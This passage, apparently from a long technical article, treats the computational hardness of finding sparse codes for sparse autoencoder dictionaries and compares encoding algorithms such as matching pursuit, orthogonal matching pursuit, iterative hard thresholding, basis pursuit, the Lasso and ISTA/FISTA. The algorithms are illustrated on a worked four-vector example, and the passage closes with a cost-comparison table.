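The theorem of Foster and colleagues allows an error that is large in absolute terms but shrinks as a share of the activation's squared length as the problem grows. For an activation of m ones, whose squared length is m, the error can be as large as m^0.99 or even closer to m. The proof reaches such errors by repeating the same coordinates many times, which multiplies the error and the squared length equally and so leaves the share unchanged. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast algorithm that always accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length with a moderate number of extra features. The codes it found might be of little use to an interpreter, since the earlier example with apostrophes accounted for 90 per cent with the wrong feature.

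More recent work relates the difficulty to the dictionary's restricted condition number κ, which compares how much the dictionary stretches different sparse codes. For two unit vectors with an inner product of 0.95, the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally long, but their reconstructions have squared lengths of 3.9 and 0.1, so κ is at least 39. A few near-duplicate vectors are therefore enough to make κ large. According to *The Condition-Number Barrier in Sparse Least Squares* (2026), the best earlier guarantee, from Kyriakos Axiotis and Maxim Sviridenko, allows a number of features proportional to kκ. Earlier evidence that κ is unavoidable concerned particular algorithms, while the 2026 paper gives a hardness result in terms of the same κ.

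### A fixed number of features

In the reduction, k grows with the number of elements. If k is instead held constant, exhaustive search takes on the order of nᵏ steps, which is polynomial in n. With n = 16,384, there are 134 million pairs to try for k = 2, which is easy for a computer, and 7 × 10¹¹ triples for k = 3. For k = 32, the search is still polynomial in n but impractical.

A better algorithm might have a running time such as 2ᵏn³, in which the power of n does not depend on k. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2021), in *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression*, argue that no such algorithm exists. They start from the problem of finding k points in a network with weighted links, where the points must all be linked to each other and the total weight of their links must be as small as possible. The best known method tries essentially every group of k points, and many theorists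 conjecture that no method is substantially faster.

In the reduction, each point of the network becomes a dictionary vector and each pair of points becomes a coordinate. If a link has weight w, the activation has the value √w at the link's coordinate, and the vectors for its two endpoints each have the value 2√w. Suppose all chosen vectors have a coefficient of 1. If the code uses at most one endpoint, the coordinate contributes w to the squared error. If it uses both, the reconstruction is 4√w and the coordinate contributes 9w. Every link inside the chosen group therefore adds 8w, and the group with the smallest total weight gives the smallest error. Further coordinates keep the coefficients close to 1 and make the error too large if the code uses an unlinked pair.

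If the conjecture is true, then for every k ≥ 4, no algorithm can reduce the exponent k by any fixed amount, even 0.1. When the activation is an exact sparse sum, a method with exponent k − 1 is known. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan report that Aparna Gupte and Kerri Lu proved that the exponent in this case must still grow in proportion to k if satisfiability, the standard NP-hard problem of logic, needs exponential time.

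An autoencoder uses few features relative to the size of an activation, perhaps 32 for 2,304 numbers, whereas the exact-cover reduction uses one for every three coordinates. The problem is still hard at the lower ratio, because we can add coordinates where the activation is 0, along with dictionary vectors that are nonzero only there. This lowers the ratio of k to d, but any solution to the enlarged problem also gives a solution to the original one.

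### A dictionary known in advance

Natarajan's reduction doesn't show that the problem stays hard when the dictionary is fixed, as it is in a trained autoencoder. The reduction puts all the information about the sets in the dictionary and always uses an activation of all ones, so researchers would only need to store a single answer for each dictionary. With a trained autoencoder, only the activation changes, and researchers could spend months analysing the dictionary once and use the results for every token.

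*Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan, 2014) closes this gap for one family of dictionaries. Each dictionary contains a vector for every possible set of three elements, plus three vectors per set that act as switches. The activation specifies which sets are allowed. With six elements there are 20 possible sets, so the dictionary has 80 vectors in 66 dimensions, and k = 22.

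The first six coordinates require every element to be covered once, as before. Each set also has three coordinates of its own. Let a be the coefficient of the set and let b, c and e be the coefficients of its switches. For an error of 0, they must satisfy

a − b = 0, a + c = 1, e = 0 if the set is allowed

a − b = 0, a + c = 0, e = 1 if the set is forbidden

For an allowed set, the first two equations give b + c = 1, so at least one switch is nonzero. For a forbidden set, e is nonzero. The switches for the 20 sets therefore use at least 20 of the 22 available features, which leaves two for the sets that cover the six elements. If the code used a forbidden set, both b and e would be nonzero, leaving only one feature for covering, which is too few. An error of 0 is therefore possible exactly when the allowed sets contain an exact cover. Zhang and colleagues show that any code with a squared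 error below 0.25 also reveals the cover. The solution's coefficients are all zeros and ones, so forbidding negative coefficients does not make the problem easier.

There is now only one dictionary for each number of elements, and the activation specifies the allowed sets. Preprocessing can take any amount of time, as long as the data it stores is polynomial in the size of the dictionary. The class P/poly contains the problems that a fast algorithm can solve with this kind of stored data. If fast exact encoding were possible for these dictionaries, every problem in NP would be in P/poly, which theorists widely believe to be false. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that the result needs no other assumption.

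An encoder's weights are this kind of stored help, so no encoder of polynomial size could compute the exact code of every activation for the dictionaries of Zhang and colleagues, regardless of its depth or training time. The usual single-layer encoder has further limits with a different cause.

No theorem described here shows that exact encoding with a particular trained dictionary is hard after unlimited preprocessing. Zhang and colleagues designed their dictionaries to encode exact cover, with switches that no one expects to find in a language model. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024), in *Sparse Linear Regression and Lattice Problems*, object that the example gives little insight into how hard the problem is for any given matrix. The construction also uses a k of about a quarter of n, far more than an autoencoder does. Finally, a claim about how difficulty grows with size needs a family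 of ever larger dictionaries, and a trained autoencoder has only one.

Gupte and Vaikuntanathan also study preprocessing. They start from the problem of finding the lattice point closest to a given target, where a lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. This problem remains hard even when the lattice is known in advance, and they transfer this hardness to sparse approximation. But their proof works only when the error is measured by odd powers, such as the sum of absolute differences, so it does not cover the squared differences that autoencoders use.

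Known algorithms gain little from preprocessing unless k is very small. *Approximate Sparse Linear Regression* (Har-Peled, Indyk and Mahabadi, 2016) builds a search structure for every choice of k − 1 dictionary vectors. For each new activation, it looks up the best last vector for every choice and returns an answer whose error is within a chosen factor of the smallest possible. With k = 2 and 16,384 vectors, this takes 16,384 lookups instead of fitting all 134 million pairs. With k = 32, it would take about 5 × 10⁹⁶ lookups.

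Har-Peled and colleagues note that their evidence against faster methods does not rule out methods that preprocess for a very long time and then answer quickly. They describe an earlier method that answers quickly, but it needs space equal to 2 raised to some power of k·log n. For k = 32 and n = 16,384, this is 2⁴⁴⁸, or about 10¹³⁵, even if the power is 1.

### Typical activations

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an algorithm could fail on a few contrived activations and still find the exact code for nearly every activation that a language model produces. Fortnow notes more generally that P and NP could differ while practical solvers work well on the problems people care about.

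Gupte and colleagues also construct random instances of sparse recovery that are hard on average if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. Recent cryptographic standards rely on the same assumption. Solving the lattice problem means choosing a sign for each basis vector, and the construction turns this into a choice of features. With 12 basis vectors and k = 3, for example, they split the basis into three groups of four. Each group has 16 possible sign patterns, and each pattern becomes one dictionary vector, for a total of 48. Extra coordinates force the code to use one vector from each group, so its three features select one of 4,096 combinations of signs. Gupte and colleagues describe this as the first average-case hardness result for sparse regression. The matrices are badly conditioned, but they still contain enough information to identify the right code.

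However, bad conditioning does not always make the problem hard. *On the Power of Preconditioning in Sparse Linear Regression* (2021) gives a fast method for some very badly conditioned matrices, including those whose columns depend on each other like successive values in a time series.

*Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (Chandrasekaran, Meka and Stavropoulos, 2025) allows almost any matrix but assumes that the true support is random. It proves that a fast algorithm then reconstructs the noiseless signal accurately with high probability. This suggests that hard cases need a support chosen to fit the matrix, as in the construction with switches.

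Their guarantee does not apply to autoencoders, though. It requires the number of coordinates to grow like k⁴. For k = 32, k⁴ is already more than a million before any other factors, while Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 coordinates. The features of a language model are also correlated, so their supports are not random. Finally, the theorem bounds the reconstruction error but does not guarantee the correct support.

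Coherence offers another way to locate the boundary between easy and hard cases. Fast algorithms provably succeed when the coherence is at most about 1/k, or about 0.03 for k = 32, as the next section explains. *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries* (Çivril, 2017) proves hardness for dictionaries of limited coherence and suggests that no condition on coherence much weaker than 1/k can guarantee that a fast algorithm succeeds. Learned dictionaries probably have higher coherence than this, but finding the exact code may still be easy in practice.

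### Exact solvers

Statisticians face the same problem when they choose the best k variables for a regression, and they have developed solvers that find the exact answer without trying every support. *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations* (Jokar and Pfetsch, 2007) applies such a method to small instances. Most of these solvers use branch and bound, which *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes. The solver gives each feature an on-off variable and divides the codes into groups according to which features are on or off. For each group it computes a lower bound on the error. If the bound is no lower than the error of the best code found so far, the solver discards the group. Otherwise it splits the group on another feature.

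The four-vector example, with nonnegative coefficients and k = 2, shows how this works. Suppose the solver has already found the pair d1 and d3, with a squared error of 0.4375. It first computes a lower bound on the error of all codes without d1 by dropping the two-vector limit and allowing all three remaining vectors. The bound is also 0.4375, so no pair without d1 can be better, and the solver discards all three such pairs at once. For codes with d1 but without d2, the bound is again 0.4375, which rules out d1 with d4. Only d1 with d2 remains, and its error is 0.

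This simple bound is of little use for a large dictionary. With coefficients of either sign, 2,304 independent vectors are enough to reproduce any activation of Gemma-2-2B exactly. In a dictionary of 16,384 vectors, the bound can therefore stay at 0 until the solver has excluded more than 14,000 of them. Practical solvers compute tighter bounds, often by adding a ridge penalty, a term that grows with the squared size of the coefficients.

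According to *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models* (2026), one approach based on the commercial solver Gurobi handles roughly 10,000 to 100,000 variables when there are enough data points and the ridge penalty is large enough. In the encoding problem, the data points correspond to the coordinates of the activation, and there are only a few thousand of them, several times fewer than the dictionary vectors. The problem also has no ridge penalty, and adding one would change which code is best.

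The number of variables alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem is to solve exactly. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* uses dictionaries of 131,072 vectors for GPT-2 XL, with about 60 active features per token. The dictionary size is only slightly above the top of the range for exact solvers, but there are about 10²²⁵ ways to choose 60 vectors from it, and each GPT-2 XL activation has only 1,600 numbers.

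Graphics processors may extend the range of problems that can be solved exactly. Standard branch and bound examines one group of candidate solutions at a time, which leaves most of a graphics processor idle, and moving only the bound calculations onto it leaves it constantly waiting for the main processor. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* instead presents a method that processes many groups together and computes the bounds, fits the coefficients and chooses the next feature on the graphics processor.

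Even when a solver stops early, the exact code's error cannot be smaller than the lowest remaining bound. Researchers could use this bound to check how far an encoder is from the optimum on a small sample of activations. But at one second per activation, encoding a million tokens this way would take eleven and a half days on one machine, and a second may not be enough.

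## Algorithms that approximate the exact code

Exact solvers are too slow for millions of activations, so researchers mostly use faster algorithms that return a good code but don't guarantee the best one. Greedy algorithms build the support one feature at a time. Thresholding algorithms adjust all the coefficients together and discard the small ones. Convex relaxation replaces the count of active features with a quantity that is easier to minimise. Each approach provably finds the right support under some condition on the dictionary, but the four-vector example violates these conditions.

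The main computation in nearly all of these algorithms is multiplying Dᵀ by a vector, which gives that vector's inner product with every dictionary vector. This takes dn multiplications, as many as the matrix multiplication in the usual encoder, so one encoder pass is a convenient unit of computation. For a dictionary of 16,384 vectors on Gemma-2-2B, a pass takes about 38 million multiplications.

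### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit starts with a code of zeros and a residual r equal to the activation x. Each step does three things:

1. Compute Dᵀr and find the dictionary vector dᵢ whose inner product with r is largest in absolute value.
2. Add this inner product, gᵢ, to the coefficient zᵢ.
3. Subtract gᵢdᵢ from r.

Because dᵢ has length 1, gᵢ is the best coefficient to add for that vector alone, and adding it reduces the squared error by gᵢ². Each step therefore reduces the error as much as any single vector can. It requires one encoder pass and a small amount of computation to update the residual. *Greed is Good* (Tropp, 2004) traces the method back to statistics, where it was known as projection pursuit regression.

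Sparse autoencoders usually need nonnegative coefficients. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) use matching pursuit as an encoder in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. At each step, the encoder chooses the vector with the largest signed inner product with the residual, so it passes over vectors that point away from the residual. They prove that the new residual is always perpendicular to the vector just chosen and that the error never increases.

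In the four-vector example, the inner products of d1, d2, d3 and d4 with x are 1, 1, 1.2 and 0. Matching pursuit therefore chooses d3, which the exact code for k = 1 also uses. The squared error falls from 2 to 0.56, and the residual is (0.28, 0.28, −0.635).

The inner products are now 0.28, 0.28, 0 and −0.635. With signed coefficients, the second step chooses d4 and gives it a coefficient of −0.635, which reduces the squared error to 0.157. With nonnegative coefficients, d1 and d2 tie. If the algorithm chooses d1, it assigns a coefficient of 0.28, which reduces the squared error to 0.482. Both versions have chosen their two features, and neither has found the pair d1 and d2.

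Further steps would not correct the mistake. The signed version keeps alternating between d3 and d4. Each step multiplies the squared error by 0.28, so the code converges to a perfect reconstruction that uses the wrong pair. The nonnegative version adds d2 with a coefficient of 0.28 and then stops at a squared error of 0.403, because no dictionary vector has a positive inner product with the residual. By then d3's coefficient of 1.2 is too large, but the algorithm cannot lower it. Costa and colleagues also state that the residual converges to the part of the activation that no combination of dictionary vectors can reach. This is true when the algorithm selects by absolute value, but it fails in this example when the algorithm selects by signed inner product, as their pseudocode does.

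Matching pursuit keeps the residual perpendicular only to the most recently chosen vector, so earlier coefficients become outdated. This may matter less when the dictionary is trained together with matching pursuit. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports that in autoencoders trained this way, the residual was often nearly perpendicular to all the vectors chosen so far.

### Orthogonal matching pursuit

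Orthogonal matching pursuit selects features in the same way, but after each selection it uses least squares to refit the coefficients of all the features chosen so far. The residual is then perpendicular to every chosen vector, so the algorithm never chooses the same one twice and has k features after k steps. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) gives the nonnegative version, which chooses the largest positive inner product and keeps the coefficients nonnegative when refitting.

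In the example, both versions again start with d3. The signed version then adds d4, and the refit gives 1.667·d3 − 0.882·d4. Both features are wrong, but the error is 0, so the mistake can't be detected from the residual. The nonnegative version adds d1 and ends with 0.4375·d1 + 0.9375·d3, which has a squared error of 0.4375, although the exact code has an error of 0.

A third step would let the nonnegative version recover the true code. The largest inner product is now d2's, at 0.4375, and a refit on d1, d2 and d3 gives coefficients of 1, 1 and 0, which removes the wrong feature, d3. The algorithm failed at k = 2 because d3 took one of the two places, leaving room for only one of the true features. Running it past k steps and then pruning can therefore help, although the surplus coefficients may not fall to exactly zero as d3's does here.

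### The exact recovery condition

Tropp found a condition that separates the supports on which orthogonal matching pursuit always works from those on which it may fail. Suppose the activation is an exact sum of the vectors in a support S. Take any other dictionary vector ψ, find the combination of the vectors in S that comes closest to it, and add up the absolute values of the coefficients in that combination. The exact recovery condition requires this sum to be below 1 for every ψ outside S:

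‖(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀψ‖₁ < 1

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. If it holds, orthogonal matching pursuit finds the true code in k steps.

To see why, suppose the algorithm has so far chosen only true features. Its residual r is then a combination of the true vectors v₁, …, v_k, so only the projection of ψ onto their span, c₁v₁ + … + c_k v_k, affects ⟨r, ψ⟩. This inner product equals c₁⟨r, v₁⟩ + … + c_k⟨r, v_k⟩, and its absolute value is at most |c₁| + … + |c_k| times the largest |⟨r, vᵢ⟩|. If the |cᵢ| sum to less than 1, some true vector has a larger absolute inner product with r than ψ does, so the algorithm chooses a true feature again.

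In the example, the closest combination of d1 and d2 to d3 is 0.6·d1 + 0.6·d2. Its coefficients sum to 1.2, so the condition fails. This sum equals the ratio of d3's inner product with x to that of either true feature.

The condition guarantees success for every activation on a support, so the algorithm can still succeed on some activations when the condition fails. If x = a·d1 + b·d2, with a at least as large as b and both positive, then the inner product with d3 is 0.6(a + b), which exceeds a only when b is more than two thirds of a. The algorithm therefore picks d3 first only when the two features are similar in strength. If they differ more, it picks the stronger one, subtracts it and then finds the other. Tropp proves a partial converse. If codes with k nonzeros are unique but the condition fails on some support, then orthogonal matching pursuit gets at least one activation on that support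 wrong.

Under the same condition, plain matching pursuit never chooses a wrong feature either, but it may choose the same features repeatedly and need more than k steps. The argument does not carry over directly to nonnegative versions, because the true vector whose inner product is largest in absolute value may have a negative inner product. *Exact Support and Vector Recovery of Constrained Sparse Vectors* (2019) shows that, in the nonnegative case, every positive code on a support can be recovered only if the support's vectors are linearly independent. If they were dependent, some small change to the positive coefficients would leave the activation the same.

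Nobody can check the exact recovery condition on every possible support of a large dictionary. Tropp shows that it holds for all codes with k nonzeros when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the coherence, which is the same limit as in the uniqueness guarantee. A finer test uses the cumulative coherence μ₁(m), the largest total of absolute inner products between one dictionary vector and m others. The condition holds whenever

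μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1

Tropp illustrates the difference with an infinite dictionary of decaying signals, in which vectors i and j have an inner product of 0.2 to the power |i − j|. The coherence is 0.2, so the coherence test guarantees recovery for at most two active features. But each vector overlaps noticeably with only a few neighbours, so μ₁(m) stays below 0.5 for every m, and greedy recovery works for any number of active features. In the four-vector example, μ₁(1) is 0.6 and μ₁(2) is 1.2, so the μ₁ test also fails for k = 2.

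It would also fail for a dictionary of realistic size, even a random one. Among 16,384 random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the 32 that overlap most with a given vector have inner products of about 0.07 with it, which add up to more than 2. But these worst-case tests require success even if the active features are the ones most easily confused with some other vector, which rarely happens when supports are random.

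The guarantees are weaker when the activation is only approximately sparse. Tropp proves that if μ₁(k) is at most 1/3, the residual of orthogonal matching pursuit is at most √(1 + 6k) times as long as that of the exact code. With 32,768 vectors on Gemma-2-2B and the smallest possible coherence, the corresponding coherence bound covers k up to 16, where the residual could be almost ten times as long as that of the exact code. Tropp regards the theorem as qualitative. *Sparse Recovery with Orthogonal Matching Pursuit under RIP* (Zhang, 2010) uses restricted isometry instead, and proves that the algorithm recovers the coefficients stably under noise if restricted isometry holds at an order proportional to k.

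### Gradient pursuit

The refit in orthogonal matching pursuit requires few operations, but standard routines do it by factorising a matrix column by column, which suits graphics processors poorly. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Gradient Pursuits*, replace it with a single gradient step on the chosen coefficients. The algorithm selects a feature as before and adds it to S, the set of features chosen so far. Let g be Dᵀr with every entry outside S set to zero, and let c = Dg. The update is

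z ← z + a·g, r ← r − a·c, with a = ⟨r, c⟩/‖c‖²

The vector g is the direction in which the squared error falls fastest if only the chosen coefficients may change. It requires no extra computation, because the selection step has already computed Dᵀr. The given step size is the value of a that minimizes the new squared error, ‖r‖² − 2a⟨r, c⟩ + a²‖c‖², which is a parabola in a.

Blumensath and Davies prove that each step of gradient pursuit reduces the squared error by at least a fixed fraction that depends only on the dictionary. Matching pursuit has a better known bound, but gradient pursuit did better in their experiments, which used signals generated from random dictionaries of 256 vectors in 128 dimensions. With 12 active features, orthogonal matching pursuit needed 12 steps to reduce the error to zero, gradient pursuit needed slightly more, and matching pursuit needed nearly 100. They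 also tested a variant that takes the previous direction into account when choosing the next, as conjugate gradient methods do. It recovered the exact support in 90 per cent of trials with up to 28 active features. Matching pursuit reached that rate only with fewer than 20, and orthogonal matching pursuit did best.

In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Lewis Smith adapted gradient pursuit to sparse autoencoder dictionaries. The nonnegative version selects features by signed inner product and sets any negative coefficient to zero after the gradient step. A feature leaves the chosen set when its coefficient reaches zero, whereas plain matching pursuit with nonnegative coefficients cannot drop a feature. The algorithm computes the step size before this clipping, so the step size is not always optimal. The algorithm can also choose the same feature twice and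 return fewer than k features, but Smith found that this rarely happened.

Every operation in this version is a matrix multiplication or acts on each entry separately. A GPU can therefore process a large batch of activations at once, and researchers can insert the reconstructions into a running language model without moving data to the CPU. The hardware argument against orthogonal matching pursuit has since weakened, because *Efficient batched CPU/GPU implementation of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Python* (2024) provides a version that processes batches on GPUs.

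On the example, gradient pursuit gives the same results as matching pursuit for two steps. After the first step the residual is perpendicular to d3, so the gradient for d3 is zero and the second step changes only the new coefficient. The squared error after two steps is again 0.482 with nonnegative coefficients and 0.157 with signed ones. The methods differ from the third step onwards. When the nonnegative version adds d2, it also lowers d3's coefficient from 1.2 to 0.843. The squared error falls to 0.255, compared with 0.403 for matching pursuit, but the code then has three active features, one more than the limit.

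### Iterative hard thresholding

Iterative hard thresholding works on all the coefficients together. It repeats the update

z ← H_k(z + t·Dᵀ(x − Dz))

where t is a step size and H_k keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. A nonnegative version sets negative entries to zero first. The part inside the brackets is a gradient step that reduces the squared error, and H_k then returns the result to the set of allowed codes. Unlike the greedy methods, the algorithm can replace any feature at any step.

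The step size t must be small enough for the process to converge. Any t below 1/‖D‖² is safe, where ‖D‖² is the largest factor by which D can multiply the squared length of a code. This factor is at least n/d, so for 16,384 vectors in 2,304 dimensions the safe step is at most 0.14. Each update multiplies once by D and once by Dᵀ. Since the code has only k nonzeros, the product with D uses only k columns, and the update takes little more compute than one encoder pass.

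Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Iterative Hard Thresholding for Compressed Sensing*, prove a strong guarantee for suitably scaled dictionaries. If the true code z₀ has k nonzeros and the noise has length ε, then after T steps

‖z − z₀‖ ≤ 2⁻ᵀ‖z₀‖ + 4ε

Without noise, the bound on the distance to the true code halves at every step. If 32 features are active with equal strength, the length of z₀ is 5.7 times a single coefficient, so after three steps the distance is below one coefficient. Missing any true feature would produce an error of at least one coefficient, so the support must already be correct.

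The guarantee requires restricted isometry at order 3k, with a constant below 1/15 under the definition used earlier. At order 2, that constant is the coherence. The guarantee therefore does not apply if any pair of dictionary vectors has an inner product above 0.067, even for k = 1. A random dictionary of 16,384 vectors in 2,304 dimensions would have a pair with an inner product of about 0.12, and learned dictionaries very probably have much closer pairs.

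In the example, ‖D‖² is 2, so the step should be just under 0.5. From a code of zeros, the first gradient step gives about (0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0). Keeping the two largest entries leaves d3 and either d1 or d2, say d1. Further updates bring the coefficients to 0.4375 for d1 and 0.9375 for d3, with a squared error of 0.4375. Each gradient step then gives d2 about 0.22, which H_k discards because d1's coefficient is larger. The signed version ends at the same code. The true code is also a fixed point, since its residual is zero, but the algorithm does not reach it from a code of zeros.

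### Basis pursuit

Convex relaxation changes the problem so that it no longer has such traps. Basis pursuit replaces the number of nonzeros with the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients:

minimise ‖z‖₁ over all codes with Dz = x

The objective and the set of codes that satisfy Dz = x are both convex, so any local minimum is a global minimum. The problem is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve in polynomial time.

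Minimising ‖z‖₁ over the codes that reproduce x tends to give a sparse code because the codes with ‖z‖₁ at most some value form a solid with its corners on the coordinate axes. As that value grows from zero, the solid expands until it first touches the set of codes that reproduce x, usually at a corner or an edge, where many coefficients are zero. Minimising the sum of squares corresponds to expanding a sphere instead, which has no corners and typically touches the set where no coefficient is zero.

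In the example, basis pursuit returns the true code. Replacing 0.6 of d1 and 0.6 of d2 with one unit of d3 removes 1.2 from the sum, but adds 1 for d3 and 0.529 for the d4 needed to cancel d3's third coordinate. The code on d3 and d4 has a sum of 2.549, compared with 2 for the true code.

Tropp proves that the exact recovery condition is also sufficient for basis pursuit. Suppose the condition holds and some other code reproduces the same activation. If we replace each vector in that other code with the closest combination of true vectors, we get back the true code. The replacement never increases the sum of absolute values, and it reduces the sum for every vector outside the true support, so the true code has the smaller sum. The condition is not necessary, because basis pursuit succeeds in the example even though the condition fails there.

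If coefficients cannot be negative, even the minimisation is sometimes unnecessary. *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (2013) derives conditions under which a system has only one nonnegative solution, whether or not that solution is sparse. The example has only one, because any exact code that uses d3 needs a negative amount of d4. When only some coefficients must be nonnegative, the paper finds that imposing the constraint improves both basis pursuit and a greedy method.

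The evidence is mixed on which approach recovers more codes in practice. Tropp cites experiments that favour basis pursuit over orthogonal matching pursuit, while *Gradient Pursuits* cites cases where greedy methods do better than convex ones.

Requiring Dz to equal x exactly is a more serious problem for language models. An activation that is a sparse sum plus noise generally has no sparse exact code, so basis pursuit would use about as many features as the activation has coordinates, which is 2,304 for Gemma-2-2B. If the coefficients must be nonnegative, there may be no exact code.

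### The Lasso

The Lasso allows some error. It minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the penalty λ sets the trade-off between error and coefficient size. A ReLU autoencoder has a similar objective in training. *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps* (2011) discusses basis pursuit and the Lasso together and gives a greedy algorithm for problems of this type that is very similar to matching pursuit, so the boundary between the families is not sharp.

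The penalty makes both large and small coefficients too small, an effect called shrinkage. With a single dictionary vector whose inner product with x is 1, a coefficient of 1 − λ minimizes the penalized objective, although 1 would give a smaller error. Penalizing the number of nonzero coefficients does not cause shrinkage, because increasing the coefficient of an active feature does not increase that penalty.

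For the four-vector example with λ = 0.1, the Lasso returns (0.857, 0.857, 0.071, 0). The first two coefficients are 14 per cent below their true values, and d3 has a small coefficient although it is absent from x. The squared error is 0.021.

Shrinkage causes the false activation. At a solution, each feature with a positive coefficient has an inner product of λ with the residual, and no feature has a larger one. If only d1 and d2 were active, they would each have a coefficient of 0.9 and the residual would be (0.1, 0.1, 0). Its inner product with d3 is 0.12, which exceeds λ = 0.1, so activating d3 lowers the objective. A coefficient of 0.071 brings the inner product down to 0.1.

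The exact recovery condition matters here too, since 0.12 is 1.2 times the penalty. If the condition holds and there is no noise, the residual left by the true features has an inner product below λ with every other vector, so the Lasso never activates a false feature, though it may drop weak true ones. In the example, however, no penalty gives the right support. For any λ between 0 and 0.7, d3 has a coefficient of 0.714λ alongside the two true features. Between 0.7 and 1.2, d3 is the only active feature, and above 1.2 the code is empty. No penalty produces a code with exactly two features, so k can be hard to control through λ.

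A second stage can correct both faults by keeping the k largest coefficients and refitting them by least squares. In the example, this recovers the true code for any penalty below about 0.47. Above that, d3's coefficient is among the two largest, so refitting only improves the fit of the wrong support.

### ISTA and FISTA

The lecture notes *ORF523 ISTA and FISTA* (2013) explain how to exploit the form of the Lasso objective, which is the sum of a smooth part, the squared error, and a simple part that is not smooth, the penalty. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, takes a gradient step on the first part and then deals with the second exactly. *The Proximal Gradient Method* gives the general formula, which for the Lasso becomes

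z ← S(z + t·Dᵀ(x − Dz))

The function S is soft thresholding, which moves each entry towards zero by tλ and sets entries with absolute value below tλ to zero. If coefficients cannot be negative, S subtracts tλ and sets negative results to zero. This is a ReLU with an offset, so a single ISTA step looks much like an encoder. Iterative hard thresholding keeps a fixed number of entries and leaves their values unchanged, whereas ISTA applies a fixed threshold and also shrinks the entries it keeps.

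With t = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the nonnegative version starts from zeros and reaches (0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0) after one step, so d3 has the largest coefficient. Later steps use the residual to move weight gradually from d3 to d1 and d2. The code is (0.54, 0.54, 0.52, 0) after three steps, and d3's coefficient takes about 50 steps to come within 0.01 of its final value of 0.071. Progress is slow because exchanging d3 for d1 and d2 changes the reconstruction very little, so the gradient in that direction is small. An ISTA run that stops early can therefore be far from the right code even when its reconstruction error is low.

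Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, introduced FISTA to speed this up. Before each step, it moves the code further in the direction of its last change:

v = z_T + w(z_T − z_{T−1})

and then applies the ISTA update to v. The weight w starts at 0 and rises towards 1 on a fixed schedule, so the extra work is negligible. After T steps, the gap between ISTA's objective and the minimum is at most proportional to 1/T, while Beck and Teboulle prove a bound proportional to 1/T² for FISTA. In the example, their bounds guarantee a gap below 0.01 after 148 steps of ISTA or 24 of FISTA.

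ISTA and FISTA both converge to the Lasso's solution. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that restricted isometry ensures that basis pursuit, ISTA and FISTA converge to the unique sparse code that fits the activation. With a fixed positive penalty λ, this can be only approximately true of ISTA and FISTA, because the Lasso shrinks the coefficients. Even if the dictionary vectors were perpendicular, every coefficient would be too small by λ. Lowering λ reduces this bias but usually slows convergence.

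### What the algorithms cost

Computed directly, 32 steps of orthogonal matching pursuit take about 32 encoder passes. Most of this work is avoidable when many activations share a dictionary. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2008), in *Efficient Implementation of the K-SVD Algorithm using Batch Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, compute all the inner products between dictionary vectors once and store them in a matrix G = DᵀD. The inner products with the residual are then

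Dᵀr = Dᵀx − Gz

Computing Dᵀx takes one encoder pass per activation, and computing Gz uses only the few columns of G where z is nonzero, so the algorithm never has to compute the residual itself. For 100,000 signals of 256 numbers each, with 512 dictionary vectors and eight active features per signal, Rubinstein and colleagues count 214 billion operations for the standard method and 31 billion with stored inner products.

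The saving is larger for a dictionary the size of an autoencoder's. With 16,384 vectors on Gemma-2-2B and k = 32, their formulas give 32.1 encoder passes per activation for the standard method and 1.24 with stored inner products. Computing G takes as much work as 8,192 passes, so using stored inner products reduces total work after about 270 activations. Storing G at four bytes per number takes about one gigabyte, but almost 70 for a dictionary of 131,072 vectors.

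Orthogonal matching pursuit can therefore need only a quarter more arithmetic than a single-pass encoder. The difference in running time is larger, because each of its 32 steps has to wait for the one before, while an encoder does all its work in one large multiplication that the hardware runs efficiently.

Gradient pursuit needs one to three encoder passes per step. Blumensath and Davies count two products with the dictionary. Google DeepMind's version uses three because it multiplies by the whole dictionary even when few coefficients are nonzero. Accelerators handle this dense multiplication better than sparse arithmetic. For basis pursuit, interior-point solvers must build and solve a system of d equations at every step, and building it takes work on the order of d encoder passes.

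The table compares the methods for an activation with k active features. The guarantees assume signed coefficients and no noise, and the amounts of computation assume no stored inner products. The last column gives the nonnegative code each method returns for the four-vector example, using two steps for the greedy methods and λ = 0.1 for the Lasso.

| Method | What it minimises | What it guarantees | Cost in encoder passes | Code for the example |
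|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | Squared error, by adding to one coefficient at a time | Chooses only true features under the exact recovery condition, but may need more than k steps | k for k steps | 0.28·d1 + 1.2·d3 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | Squared error, with a full refit after each choice | True code in k steps under the exact recovery condition | About k | 0.4375·d1 + 0.9375·d3 |
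| Gradient pursuit | Squared error, with one gradient step after each choice | Chooses only true features under the exact recovery condition, but may need more than k steps | k to 3k for k steps | 0.28·d1 + 1.2·d3 |
| Iterative hard thresholding | Squared error over codes with at most k nonzeros | Error bound halves at each step if the restricted isometry constant at order 3k is below 1/15 | About 1 per step | 0.4375·d1 + 0.9375·d3 |
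| Basis pursuit | Sum of absolute coefficients, with exact reconstruction | True code under the exact recovery condition | On the order of d per interior-point step | d1 + d2 |
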